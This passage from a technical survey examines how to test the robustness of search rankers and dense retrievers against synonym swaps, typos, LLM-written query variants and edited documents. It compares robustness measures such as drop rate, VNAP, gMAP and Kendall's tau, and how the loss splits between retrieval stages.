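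The word similarity threshold had the largest effect. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other two checks, the success rate rose again to between 53% and 87%. Removing only the grammar checker barely changed the result. The choice of replacement words is therefore the first priority when generating queries with synonyms.

Some of the lost attacks may have been valid, because a strict threshold also blocks some good synonyms. The classifiers still had real weaknesses. Changing "film" to "films" changed one review's classification from negative to positive. But most of the reported failures depended on replacements that the stricter rules exclude.

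Loose rules had also distorted the comparison between the attacks. TextFooler had a higher reported success rate than GeneticAttack. But when Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same rules, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. Robustness tests for rankers are just as hard to compare when they use different synonym rules.

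### Generated typing errors and real ones

Typing errors rarely obscure a query's meaning, but it is harder to tell whether generated errors resemble the ones people make. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) combines random edits and keyboard slips, which imitate typing mistakes, with a dictionary of common misspellings. The dictionary adds errors such as "comittee", which come from not knowing how to spell a word.

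The damage from a typo depends heavily on which letter changes. BERT splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. "Information" is one piece, but "infromation" is split into "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion". Zhuang and Zuccon (2022), in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, found larger losses in effectiveness when a typo changed more of these pieces. They therefore generated typos for each query ten times and averaged the results, so that the outcome would not depend on a few letter choices. *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2024) follows the same procedure.

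Zhuang and Zuccon also built DL-Typo, a set of 60 real misspelled queries from an AOL search log, with corrections by human annotators. They ran both versions of each query through seven retrievers and judged the top ten MS MARCO passages from every run, about 64 passages per query. Because the judged passages include those found with the misspelled queries, these seven retrievers do not lose credit for unjudged results in the top ten.

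The table compares nDCG@10 on this set with nDCG@10 on the TREC 2019 queries with generated typos. CharacterBERT processes words letter by letter, and the version here was also specially trained on typos.

| Retriever | TREC 2019, original | TREC 2019, generated typos | Drop | DL-Typo, corrected | DL-Typo, real typos | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.497 | 0.256 | 48% | 0.527 | 0.212 | 60% |
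| BERT dense retriever | 0.608 | 0.298 | 51% | 0.722 | 0.283 | 61% |
| CharacterBERT with typo training | 0.643 | 0.519 | 19% | 0.706 | 0.473 | 33% |

Real typos reduce the effectiveness of all three retrievers more than generated typos do, but the retrievers rank in the same order on both sets. Generated typos therefore seem reasonable for comparing retrievers but less reliable for predicting how much effectiveness a search engine will lose. The evidence that they predict losses less reliably is thin, because the two sets contain different queries with different judgements. DL-Typo is also small, and it does not reflect how often each error occurs, because Zhuang and Zuccon took 15 queries from each of four error types. Adding generated typos to the 60 corrected queries and judging any new passages retrieved would give a cleaner comparison.

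A search engine may also fix a typo before the query reaches the ranker. When Zhuang and Zuccon ran the real misspelled queries through Microsoft's Bing spell checker before retrieval, the BERT retriever scored 0.716, almost as high as on the human-corrected queries. A test of a system with a spell checker this good should include the checker or use only the errors it fails to fix.

### Rewording by language models

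The rule-based generators change one word or letter at a time. A large language model can rewrite the whole query or write a new one from a description of what the searcher wants. In *Can Generative LLMs Create Query Variants for Test Collections?*, Alaofi, Gallagher and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the backstories from UQV100 and compared its queries with those of the crowd workers. The prompt included one example backstory with human queries. Without this example, the model tended to write long questions.

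GPT-3.5 reproduced at least 10.3% of the human queries word for word, with the exact share depending on its settings. When Alaofi and colleagues ignored differences in punctuation, word forms, common words and word order, the best setting reproduced 18.7%. Some mismatch is expected because different people often write different queries too, and a larger crowd might have written some of the queries that only GPT-3.5 produced.

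The documents that the queries retrieve matter more for a robustness test. Alaofi and colleagues used BM25 to collect the top ten documents for every variant of a topic. The human variants retrieved about 191 different documents per topic, and the GPT variants retrieved between 94 and 105. There were more human variants, but the human pool also grew more per added variant. A test that uses only model-written queries could therefore miss some of the variation that real searchers produce.

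The GPT variants also scored lower, with an nDCG@10 of 0.240 to 0.249 against 0.274 for the human ones. Part of that gap may come from missing relevance judgements, because unjudged documents counted as irrelevant and made up 31% to 37% of the GPT pools, compared with 13% of the human pool. A tester who swaps human queries for model-written ones could easily mistake the effect of missing judgements for a lack of robustness.

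GPT-3.5 is old, but later research has not settled the matter. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) cites a comparison in which model-written queries varied more in syntax than human ones but led to different evaluation results. The conclusion was that language models cannot yet replace human searchers in such research. *The "Curse of Knowledge"* itself traces where the concepts in model-written queries come from, including concepts that belong to the answer. Asked to reword "who is the bad guy in lord of the rings", a model might write "sauron lord of the rings villain". This query makes the search much easier, but a person who didn't know the answer could not have typed it. A check that only compares meanings could still accept it.

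More specific instructions may make the variants more realistic. In *Demographically-inspired query variants using an LLM*, Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues have a model write variants with the same meaning for different user profiles, which vary in traits such as command of the language and knowledge of the subject. The profiles at least make explicit whose queries the test is meant to represent. Each variant must still be checked, because the model may change the meaning even when told to keep it.

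Testers can also look for variants among queries that people have already typed. *Revisiting Query Variants* (2025) does this to predict how well a query will perform. The method finds similar queries in a large collection, then keeps those whose search results overlap most with the original's. That last step would be a mistake in a robustness test, because it favours rewordings that barely change the results and discards the ones most likely to expose a weakness. Testers can still take candidates from a query log, but should decide which to keep by reading the queries, before looking at any rankings.

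## Choosing the score that measures the loss

A tester runs each ranker on the original text and on valid variants of it, then uses a score to express the difference between the rankings as a number. The choice of score can reverse the result. In the 2021 study by Wu and colleagues, the ranker that performed worst on correctly spelled queries was the most robust of the eleven by the study's measure, because typing errors barely changed its score.

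The study predates rankers built on large language models, so its findings about which rankers did best are out of date. It is still useful because it applied several measures to the same rankers and reported the scores behind them, so readers can see how each measure behaves.

### Eleven rankers and five tasks

Two of the rankers, BM25 and query likelihood, are word-matching formulas. Query likelihood scores a document by how probable the query's words are given the words in the document. Another three, Prank, RankSVM and LambdaMART, learn to combine hand-made features such as word counts, BM25 scores and document length. Prank and RankSVM are linear (they add up weighted features), while LambdaMART uses a large set of decision trees.

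DSSM, DRMM, Conv-KNRM and Duet are neural rankers without a pretrained language model. The last two rankers build on BERT. One is a cross-encoder, called BERT below. The other, ColBERT, encodes the query and the document separately, with one vector per token, and compares those vectors. The learned rankers reordered candidates from an earlier search, at most 100 per query.

Wu and colleagues tested these rankers on five tasks:

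| Task | Data | Measure | Held up best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even performance across queries | Robust04, MQ2007, MS MARCO documents | Spread of scores and number of failed queries | BERT and ColBERT |
| Types of query absent from training | MS MARCO, split into five types | Drop rate | BM25 and query likelihood |
| Collections absent from training | Robust04, MQ2007, MS MARCO | Drop rate | Query likelihood |
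| Altered queries | MS MARCO, 5,193 test queries | Drop rate | DSSM |
| Edited documents | ASRC, 31 queries | Change in the order | BM25 and query likelihood |

Robust04 has 250 queries and 528,000 news articles, and MQ2007 has 1,692 queries for pages from US government websites. ASRC comes from a competition in which students edited documents to make them rank higher.

Wu and colleagues concluded that neural rankers were generally less robust than other rankers on three of the five tasks. The exceptions were evenness of performance across queries and robustness to altered queries. The result for altered queries depends on measuring the loss as a share of the original score.

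### Relative and absolute loss

The drop rate is the change in a score divided by the score before the change:

$$\text{DR} = \frac{P_t - P_o}{P_o}$$

Here P_o is the average score on the original queries and P_t the average on the altered ones. A loss gives a negative value.

A program simulated typing errors by picking a random word in each query and adding, removing or replacing one letter, or swapping two neighbouring letters. It left the first and last letters alone, because people can usually still read a word whose inner letters are jumbled. To add a second error, it repeated this on the altered query. The scores below are MRR@100, which is MRR counting only the top 100 places. The last two columns compare queries with two errors to queries with none.

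| Ranker | No errors | One error | Two errors | Drop rate | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSSM | 0.1220 | 0.1210 | 0.1209 | −0.9% | 0.0011 |
| LambdaMART | 0.2710 | 0.2353 | 0.2100 | −22.5% | 0.0610 |
| BM25 | 0.2612 | 0.2004 | 0.1453 | −44.4% | 0.1159 |
| BERT | 0.2798 | 0.2026 | 0.1376 | −50.8% | 0.1422 |
| ColBERT | 0.3360 | 0.2605 | 0.1640 | −51.2% | 0.1720 |

DSSM is the best of the eleven rankers by drop rate, and ColBERT is the worst. But ColBERT scores higher on queries with two errors than DSSM does on queries with none, so a searcher who types badly would still be better off with ColBERT.

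BERT beats BM25 by 0.019 on clean queries and by 0.002 on queries with one error, but trails it by 0.008 on queries with two. Readers couldn't see this reversal from either the clean scores or the drop rates alone. ColBERT stays ahead of BM25 throughout, but its lead shrinks from 0.075 to 0.019. ColBERT also ranks first among the eleven rankers with no errors and with one, but LambdaMART overtakes it at two.

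Whether that should affect the choice of ranker depends on how often people make two errors. If a share p of queries has two errors and the rest have none, LambdaMART has the higher average only when

$$0.2100p + 0.2710(1-p) > 0.1640p + 0.3360(1-p)$$

which requires p to be above 59%. Few search engines receive queries that bad, so ColBERT is the better choice despite losing more by either measure.

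Relative and absolute loss can also rank models differently. After one error, BM25 has the smaller absolute loss (0.061, against 0.076 for ColBERT), but ColBERT loses a smaller share of its original score (22.5%, against 23.3% for BM25). Wu and colleagues report a 26.1% drop for ColBERT, which does not match their own scores and places ColBERT below BM25 in their robustness ranking.

Unlike the drop rate, absolute loss shows how much of the score a perfect repair could recover, such as a spell checker that corrected every error before ranking. On queries with two errors, such a checker would add 0.172 to ColBERT's score and almost nothing to DSSM's. The drop rate is more useful for comparing results across collections, because an absolute loss of 0.05 may be a small part of one score and most of another.

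A drop rate also depends on whether scores are averaged before or after the rate is calculated. Suppose the relevant document for one query falls from rank 1 to rank 2, while for another it rises from rank 50 to rank 25. The average reciprocal rank falls from 0.51 to 0.27, a drop of 47%. Calculating a rate for each query first gives −50% and +100%, an average gain of 25%. Wu and colleagues average the scores first, which is safer because single-query rates give large weight to tiny score changes far down the list and are undefined when the original score is zero.

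### What the altered queries tested

Wu and colleagues attribute DSSM's small loss to the way it breaks each word into overlapping pieces of a few letters. If the pieces are three characters long and a marker is added at each end of the word, "villain" has seven pieces, and changing it to "villoin" leaves four of them unchanged. A ranker that treats "villoin" as an unknown word loses the whole word.

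This explanation is plausible for typing errors, but the study also added a word to each query, removed one, or replaced one with a random word. Replacing a word removes most or all of its letter pieces, yet DSSM's score fell only from 0.1220 to 0.1208. A more likely explanation is that DSSM's ranking depended little on any particular word in the query. DSSM also performed much worse than query likelihood, which scored 0.2221.

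The word edits are a poor test of robustness because many of them change what the query asks for. The MS MARCO queries in the study average about six words, so removing or replacing one word can easily remove the subject. ColBERT's 33.9% drop under word edits therefore reflects both harmful fragility and correct responses to a different query. After these edits, ColBERT still scored 0.2221, well above DSSM, while LambdaMART scored highest at 0.2483.

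The candidate documents also limit what the test can show. In the study's formula, the program changes the query but leaves the list of documents alone:

$$P_t = \mathbb{E}\big[M(\pi(a(q), D_q, f), y)\big]$$

Here a(q) is the altered query, D_q the list of candidates for the original query, π the order that ranker f gives them, y the relevance judgements, and M the score. For MS MARCO, D_q was an official list of 100 documents that a query likelihood model retrieved. A typing error could move the relevant document down that list but not remove it. The drop rates for BERT and ColBERT therefore measure damage to the reranker alone. In a working search engine, the error would also reach the retriever unless something corrected it first.

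Wu and colleagues do not specify whether BM25 and query likelihood reordered the same lists or searched the collection again with the altered queries. If these two methods searched again, their test was harder than that of the learned rankers, which would make BERT's fall below BM25 even more striking.

A fixed list also prevents scores from falling to zero. If the list contains the one relevant document, putting all 100 candidates in random order gives an average reciprocal rank of

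$$\frac{1}{100}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{100}\right) \approx 0.052$$

The floor for the whole test is a little lower because some lists lack the relevant document. DSSM starts much closer to this floor than ColBERT does, so its score has less room to fall. The tester can show the floor by scoring a random order alongside the rankers.

### Spread across queries

Wu and colleagues also asked how evenly each ranker performed on unaltered queries. Their main measure starts from average precision (AP), which takes the share of relevant documents among all results down to each relevant document, then averages those shares:

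$$\text{AP}(q) = \frac{1}{R_q}\sum_{k=1}^{R_q}\frac{k}{o_k}$$

R_q is the number of relevant documents for query q, and o_k is the rank of the k-th one. In the earlier list for "who is the bad guy in lord of the rings", passages with a grade above 0 are at ranks 2, 3 and 5, so the average precision is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/5) ÷ 3 = 0.59. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of this score over all queries.

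The variance of normalised average precision (VNAP) measures the spread relative to the mean. The usual way to normalise is to divide each query's AP by the MAP, which gives

$$\text{VNAP} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(\frac{\text{AP}(q)}{\text{MAP}}-1\right)^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(\text{AP})}{\text{MAP}^2}$$

A lower value means more even performance. In this form, a low mean alone raises the value. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is why DSSM had the highest VNAP on MS MARCO.

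Worse still, plain variance can make a ranker that usually fails look more robust than one that succeeds more often. Suppose every query has an AP of either 1 (success) or 0 (failure). If a share p succeeds, the MAP is p, the variance is p(1 − p), and the VNAP is (1 − p)/p. A ranker that succeeds on 10% of queries then has a variance of 0.09, while one that succeeds on 50% has a variance of 0.25. The 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues still defines this form of robustness as a plain variance below a threshold δ, a condition that a uniformly bad ranker would meet.

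Normalising puts the better ranker first, since the VNAP falls from 9 at 10% success to 1 at 50%. But in this example the VNAP depends only on p, which is also the MAP, so it adds no information. The relationship is almost as close in real results. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.9869 between MAP and VNAP, without naming the collection, so a straight line based on MAP accounts for 97% of the variation in VNAP between rankers (0.9869² ≈ 0.974). When both scores improve, the VNAP improvement mostly repeats the MAP result.

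VNAP is informative only where it departs from that pattern. Wu and colleagues found that BERT and ColBERT had a lower MAP than BM25 on Robust04 (0.211 and 0.199 against 0.216) but also a lower VNAP. This is some evidence that their performance was more even than their averages would predict.

Two further measures focus on queries that go badly. The geometric mean average precision is

$$\text{gMAP} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\ln(\text{AP}(q)+\varepsilon)\right)-\varepsilon$$

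where ε is a small positive number that prevents the logarithm of zero. Two queries with APs of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same MAP as two with 0.9 and 0.1, but a gMAP of about 0.5 rather than 0.3. Doubling an AP from 0.01 to 0.02 raises gMAP by about as much as doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8, as long as ε is much smaller than either.

The choice of ε matters when a query fails completely. For two queries with APs of 1 and 0, the gMAP is 0.031 if ε is 0.001 and 0.003 if ε is 0.00001. Two published gMAPs are hard to compare unless both papers state ε.

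The last measure, which Wu and colleagues write as %no, is the share of queries with no relevant document in the top ten:

$$\%\text{no} = \frac{100}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{no relevant document at ranks 1 to 10}\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is easy to interpret, but on MS MARCO it gives the same information as recall at ten, the share of relevant documents that appear in the top ten. Each query there has one relevant document, so the share of queries whose relevant document is missing from the top ten is 100% minus the recall. ColBERT has a recall of 62.12% and a %no of 37.88%, and the two figures also add up to 100% for each of the other ten rankers.

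Robust04 has about 70 relevant documents per query, so the measures can rank the models differently there. BERT has the highest gMAP, at 0.107 against 0.095 for BM25. BM25 has the lowest %no, at 8.0% against 9.2% for BERT and 14.9% for ColBERT. The gap between BM25 and BERT is about three queries, so it's weak evidence for BM25. ColBERT has a lower VNAP than BM25 but leaves about 17 more queries without a relevant result. Someone choosing a search engine would probably care more about those 17 queries than about VNAP.

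### New query types and new collections

For the query-type task, Wu and colleagues divided MS MARCO questions by whether they ask for a location, a number, a person, a description or some other entity. They trained a copy of each ranker on 15,000 queries of one type and tested it on 300 queries of another. The drop rate compares that copy's score with the score of a copy trained on the test type, using the same test queries for both. Training BM25 or query likelihood only means tuning one or two settings, which leaves little room for either to become too specialised.

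When the training questions were about locations and the test questions were about numbers, ColBERT's MRR@100 was 30.2% lower than when it had trained on questions about numbers. BM25's was 6.3% lower. BM25 also had the higher score, 0.253 against 0.227, so it is the better choice whether we compare losses or scores.

That agreement is unusual. ColBERT had the highest score, or shared it, in 16 of the 20 pairings of a training type with a different test type. In the other four, which tested questions about numbers, BM25 had the highest score, once tied with LambdaMART. Wu and colleagues still rated the word-matching formulas best on this task overall because they judged it by drop rate.

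Moving to a new collection reduced performance much more. The table shows MRR@100 on the MS MARCO test queries after training on each of the three collections.

| Ranker | Trained on MS MARCO | Trained on MQ2007 | Trained on Robust04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query likelihood | 0.2495 | 0.2488 | 0.2426 |
| BM25 | 0.2782 | 0.2732 | 0.2174 |
| BERT | 0.2798 | 0.1091 | 0.1667 |
| ColBERT | 0.3360 | 0.1116 | 0.1226 |

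Here the word-matching formulas lose less in the move and score higher after it. However, the training collections differ in size as well as content. The MS MARCO training set had roughly 90,000 queries, MQ2007 about 1,350 and Robust04 200, and Wu and colleagues set aside a fifth of each for validation. Some of the loss must come from training BERT and ColBERT on so few queries.

Results in the reverse direction support this. On the Robust04 test queries, ColBERT had an nDCG@20 of 0.415 after training on MS MARCO and 0.413 after training on Robust04. BM25 fell from 0.451 to 0.400 in the same comparison. These figures are rough because there were only 50 test queries, but they do not suggest that ColBERT is less able to cope with news articles. But on MQ2007, training on MS MARCO halved ColBERT's nDCG@10, from 0.450 to 0.226, so the number of training queries cannot explain everything. To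 isolate the effect of new content, a tester would have to train on equal numbers of queries from each collection.

### Documents that students edited

The document task uses measures that ignore relevance and only compare two orders of the same documents. Top change is the share of queries for which a different document comes first after the edits:

$$\text{TC} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\mathbb{1}\left[L_1(q) \neq L'_1(q)\right]$$

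L₁ and L′₁ are the top documents before and after, and a document counts as the same one even if its author has edited it. Kendall's tau distance counts the pairs of documents that have swapped order, then divides by the number of pairs:

$$\text{KT} = \frac{\text{number of pairs in a different order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

For n = 5 documents there are ten pairs. Suppose that the original order is A, B, C, D, E:

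| New order | Top change | Kendall's tau distance |
|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D, E | 1 | 0.1 |
| A, B, E, D, C | 0 | 0.3 |
| E, A, B, C, D | 1 | 0.4 |

Kendall's tau distance counts a swap at the bottom of the ranking the same as a swap at the top, while top change counts only changes to first place. The two measures therefore put the first two rows in opposite orders.

In *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018) had already applied both measures to the competition data. The competition covered 31 queries over eight rounds, with five or six students per query. The students wrote plain-text documents of at most 150 words and earned bonus marks for ranking high. After each round they saw the ranking and all their rivals' documents, then revised their own. A LambdaMART ranker produced the rankings, and the students did not know how it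 worked.

Goren and colleagues reranked the documents from each round with their own versions of RankSVM and LambdaMART, then compared consecutive rounds. On average, the top document changed in 60% of comparisons under LambdaMART and 40% under RankSVM. The average Kendall's tau distance was 0.343 for LambdaMART and 0.264 for RankSVM, meaning that about 34% and 26% of document pairs swapped order.

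They had a mathematical reason to expect linear rankers with small weights to be steadier. A linear ranker's score is f(d) = w·d + b, where d is the list of a document's feature values and w the list of weights. If an edit changes the features by v, then

$$|f(d+v)-f(d)| = |w \cdot v| \le \|w\|\,\|v\|$$

The size of the weights, ‖w‖, limits how far an edit of a given size can move the score. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, makes ‖w‖ smaller. Goren and colleagues compared 71 versions of RankSVM and found that the rankings changed less when the weights were smaller. They conjectured that any ranker whose learned function depends less on the particular training data should produce steadier rankings. Rankings from LambdaMART also changed less when the model had fewer trees and leaves, which fits the conjecture.

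Making a ranker's weights too small can lower its quality even as its rankings become more stable. On an ordinary web collection, RankSVM's MAP rose as ‖w‖ grew to about 5, then declined. Reducing ‖w‖ from 15 to 5 therefore tended to improve both stability and quality, but reducing it further tended to improve only stability and lower quality. A tester who looked only at top change would have kept reducing ‖w‖ below 5 and missed the drop in MAP.

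A swap after a tiny edit is stronger evidence of fragility than a swap after a complete rewrite, so Goren and colleagues also weighted each swap by 1/(1 + δ), where δ measures how much the two documents' features changed. If δ is the sum of the changes to both documents, a swap counts as 0.5 when the sum is 1 and as 0.1 when it is 9. They tried three definitions of δ with both measures, and RankSVM was steadier than LambdaMART in all six cases.

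Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis with their eleven rankers. BM25 and query likelihood had the lowest top change and Kendall's tau distance, LambdaMART had the highest top change, and the neural rankers were comparable to those with hand-made features. There are two reasons to be cautious about that order.

The students wrote their edits in response to a LambdaMART ranker and learned from its rankings which changes helped. Their edits were therefore aimed at a ranker similar to the LambdaMART versions in both studies, but different from the other rankers. A fair comparison would need a separate competition for each ranker.

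Second, some of the ranking changes may be correct responses to documents that students had improved. Goren and colleagues deliberately studied only the ranking changes, not their effects on relevance, which they left to later work.

The relevance judgements in this collection can't show whether the changes were good, because judges considered 1,113 of the 1,279 documents (87%) relevant. When four out of five documents are relevant, a random order has an expected average precision of 0.86. RankSVM had a MAP of 0.846 and LambdaMART 0.825, so these high values are little evidence that either ranker ordered the documents well. The competition data shows how much realistic editing changes a ranking, but not how much it harms searchers.

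### Which scores to report together

For altered queries, a test report should give the average score before and after the change for every ranker, including BM25. Readers can calculate absolute losses and drop rates from the two scores, but they can't recover the scores from a drop rate alone. They can also use the scores to check the reported drop rates. For example, Wu and colleagues report a 24.3% drop for BM25 under word edits, but the drop calculated from their scores is 26.7%. Any overall average should weight each kind of error by how often it occurs in real queries.

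The report should give a count of failures alongside the averages. The easiest measure to understand is the share of queries with no relevant result in the top ten, before and after the change. The report should also state how many queries got better and how many got worse. Wu and colleagues mention a robustness index from research on query expansion that subtracts the second number from the first. Printing both numbers is better, because a difference of zero could mean that no query changed or that half improved and half got worse. VNAP is worth adding only if the report also shows that it differs from what MAP would predict.

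A test that edits documents should report top change or Kendall's tau distance together with nDCG@10, new judgements of the edited documents and the size of the edits. If an attacker is trying to promote one document, the attack success rate is a more direct measure, because an average over the whole list can miss that document's rise. The test should also include a few edits that ought to change the ranking, such as the negations in NevIR.

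The report also has to state the settings that affect these figures: how many of the top results are scored, the value of ε in gMAP, and whether the candidates came from the original or the altered query. Without that last detail, a reader cannot tell whether a 20% drop reflects the reranker alone or the whole search.

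## Finding which stage of the search fails and whether the loss is real

In experiments by Penha and colleagues, misspelling "theraderm" as "thrraderm" in "what is theraderm used for" lowered a BERT reranker's nDCG@10 for that query from 1 to 0. The failure may have come from BM25, which retrieved the candidates for BERT to rerank. BM25 matches whole words, so "thrraderm" probably matched no passage about Theraderm. If none of the candidates was relevant, even a perfect reranker would have scored 0.

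### Splitting the loss between the two stages

To find out which stage failed, the tester runs the changed queries twice. In one run, the changed query goes to both stages, as it would in a working search engine. In the other, the retriever gets the original query and only the reranker gets the changed one. Let S(a, b) be the average score when the retriever receives query a and the reranker receives query b, with o for the original query and v for the changed one. The total loss then splits into two parts:

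$$S(o,o)-S(v,v) = \underbrace{\big[S(o,o)-S(o,v)\big]}_{\text{reranker}} + \underbrace{\big[S(o,v)-S(v,v)\big]}_{\text{retriever}}$$

Suppose a test gives the following nDCG@10 scores. The numbers are invented, and they include a fourth combination that testers usually leave out.

| Candidates from | Reranker reads the original query | Reranker reads the changed query |
|---|---|---|
| The original query | 0.70 | 0.64 |
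| The changed query | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The total loss is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. The formula attributes 0.06 of this to the reranker and 0.14 to the retriever. If we use the fourth combination instead, changing only the retriever's query lowers the score by 0.10, and then changing the reranker's query lowers it by another 0.10. The retriever's share is therefore 70% or 50%, depending on which query changes first. The shares differ because the reranker's mistakes lower the score more when it has fewer good candidates to choose from.

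Each run measures what a particular repair would achieve, so there is no need to pick one answer. A retriever that handled the changed queries perfectly would raise the score from 0.50 to 0.64, and a reranker that did so would raise it to 0.60. A spell checker at the front of the system helps both stages and could recover the full 0.20 loss.

An easier check is to count the relevant documents among the candidates for each version of the query. This recall sets an upper limit on what any reranker could achieve, but it doesn't measure how much the reranker lost.

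### What Penha and colleagues found in 2021

Penha and colleagues tested seven rankers on 243 queries, 43 from TREC 2019 and 200 from ANTIQUE. BM25 fetched the candidates, and the neural rankers reordered the top 100. RM3 is a version of BM25 that adds words from the first results to the query, and CKNRM is a later version of KNRM that also matches short phrases. The table shows nDCG@10 on the TREC queries. The misspelling column averages the results of the three misspelling generators.

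| Ranker | Original | Misspelled | Loss | Drop | Two words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.480 | 0.250 | 0.230 | 48% | 0.480 |
| RM3 | 0.516 | 0.253 | 0.263 | 51% | 0.516 |
| KNRM | 0.502 | 0.273 | 0.228 | 46% | 0.502 |
| CKNRM | 0.493 | 0.277 | 0.216 | 44% | 0.471 |
| EPIC | 0.624 | 0.345 | 0.279 | 45% | 0.623 |
| BERT | 0.645 | 0.377 | 0.268 | 42% | 0.635 |
| T5 | 0.700 | 0.446 | 0.254 | 36% | 0.697 |

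On average, turning questions into keywords lowered scores by 0.05, swapping two words by less than 0.01, and misspelling one word by 0.25. Across all valid query variants, scores fell by an average of 20.6% on TREC and 19.2% on ANTIQUE.

The strongest ranker, T5, scored lower on misspelled queries than BM25 did on correct ones. Yet T5's lead over BM25 shrank only slightly, from 0.220 to 0.196, which we would expect if much of T5's loss came from the candidates BM25 retrieved.

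The run with fixed candidates supports this. The average drop was about 9% when only the rerankers received the changed queries, compared with about 20% when the whole search did. By the formula above, the rerankers account for 9 of the 20 percentage points and BM25 for 11. Penha and colleagues conclude that neither stage is robust, which seems right. But they give the split only as an average over all kinds of change, and typing errors probably hurt BM25 more than other changes do. The split would also differ with a dense retriever in the first stage.

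Penha and colleagues also gave BERT more candidates. With misspelled queries, BM25 found 6% of the relevant documents in its top 10, 25% in its top 100 and 48% in its top 1,000. In the published version of the study, from 2022, they report that BERT's average drop shrank from 40% to 34% and then 31% as the candidate list grew. They take the remaining drop as evidence that the reranker fails even when more relevant documents are available. This evidence is weak, and much less convincing than the run with fixed candidates, because over half of the relevant documents were still missing from the longest list.

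The shared first stage also makes it hard to tell whether different rankers make the same mistakes. For misspelled ANTIQUE queries, the changes in BERT's and T5's scores correlated at 0.80 across queries, compared with 0.51 for BM25 and T5. Penha and colleagues saw similar groupings in other results and concluded that query changes affect rankers of the same type in similar ways. BERT and T5 may well share weaknesses, but they also received the same degraded candidate lists from BM25. Repeating the comparison with fixed candidates would show how much of the similarity comes from the rerankers.

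### Combining several versions of a query

If one rewording fails where another succeeds, a search engine could run several and merge the results. Penha and colleagues did this with reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each document the score

$$\text{RRF}(d) = \sum_{i}\frac{1}{k+r_i(d)}$$

where r_i(d) is the document's rank in the i-th list and k is a constant, often 60. A document that ranks fairly high in most lists can beat one that comes first in a single list.

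Merging the results of all the generators gave scores 3% below those of the original queries on TREC and 10% below on ANTIQUE, compared with an average drop of about 20% for single variants. On TREC, the best rankers lost more than the average, with BERT down 6.5% and T5 down 7.8%, while KNRM and CKNRM lost nothing. T5 scored higher with one simple variant, the query without its most common words, than with all the lists merged (0.687 against 0.645).

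Merging only misspelled queries barely helped. T5 scored 0.465 with the three misspelled versions combined and averaged 0.446 with each separately. When every version of the query is misspelled, the relevant documents may be missing from all the lists.

Penha and colleagues compared fusion with an ideal system that always picks the best version of each query, including the original. Averaged over the seven rankers, the ideal system would score 0.645 on TREC, against 0.544 for fusion and 0.565 for the original queries. The 0.10 gap between fusion and the ideal system is an upper limit on what better selection could add. A search engine would probably gain less, because the ideal system chooses using the relevance judgements, which a search engine cannot do.

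Choosing each query's best-scoring version with hindsight produces a gain even when no kind of rewording is better on average. For example, suppose each query has eleven versions whose scores vary independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of the eleven would typically score about 0.08 above that average. The ideal system's gain over the original queries is about the same size, so it is weak evidence that a search engine could learn which version to choose.

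Hagen, Scells and Potthast (2024) repeated the study with newer models in *Revisiting Query Variation Robustness of Transformer Models*. They found that the weaknesses also affect dense retrievers built on much larger language models, though less severely. The problem is therefore not limited to BERT and T5, or to searches that begin with BM25.

### Typing errors in BERT-based dense retrievers

A dense retriever has no earlier stage that could cause its losses, so testing it alone measures its own loss. Three groups tested BERT-based retrievers on queries with generated typos and found similar losses. Zhuang and Zuccon's retriever lost 51% of its nDCG@10 on TREC 2019 queries. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, measured a fall in MRR@10 on MS MARCO from 0.281 to 0.151, or 46%. Campos, Zhai and Magnani (2023),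 in *Noise-Robust Dense Retrieval via Contrastive Alignment Post Training*, found a fall from 0.324 to 0.170 on the same collection, or 48%. The three groups trained their retrievers separately and generated typos in different ways, so a loss of around half is unlikely to be peculiar to one experiment.

If a reranker follows the retriever, whether the candidates include a relevant passage matters more than where it ranks among them. Campos and colleagues measured how often a relevant passage appeared in the top 20, 100 and 200 results, averaged over five training runs.

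| Collection | Queries | Top 20 | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Original | 71.6% | 88.8% | 93.8% |
| MS MARCO | With typos | 41.8% | 58.7% | 65.2% |
| Natural Questions | Original | 79.7% | 86.0% | 88.3% |
| Natural Questions | With typos | 67.8% | 78.7% | 81.8% |
| TriviaQA | Original | 79.4% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| TriviaQA | With typos | 72.7% | 81.2% | 83.7% |

The retriever's top-20 accuracy on MS MARCO fell from 71.6% to 41.8%, a loss of about 30 percentage points, or 42% of the original accuracy. Campos and colleagues describe this as a loss of nearly 30%, so readers who compare their figure with a relative drop from another study would think the retriever much more robust than it is.

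Campos and colleagues suggest fetching more passages and reordering them with a cross-encoder. They estimate that going from 20 to 200 passages reduces the relative loss by about half. For typos, that is true on Natural Questions, where the loss fell from 15% to 7%. On MS MARCO it fell only from 42% to 30%, and the gap in percentage points hardly changed, from 29.9 to 28.6. The top 200 passages for MS MARCO queries with typos contained a relevant passage less often than the top 20 for queries without typos. For about a third of the misspelled queries, even the top 200 contained no relevant passage, so reranking could not help.

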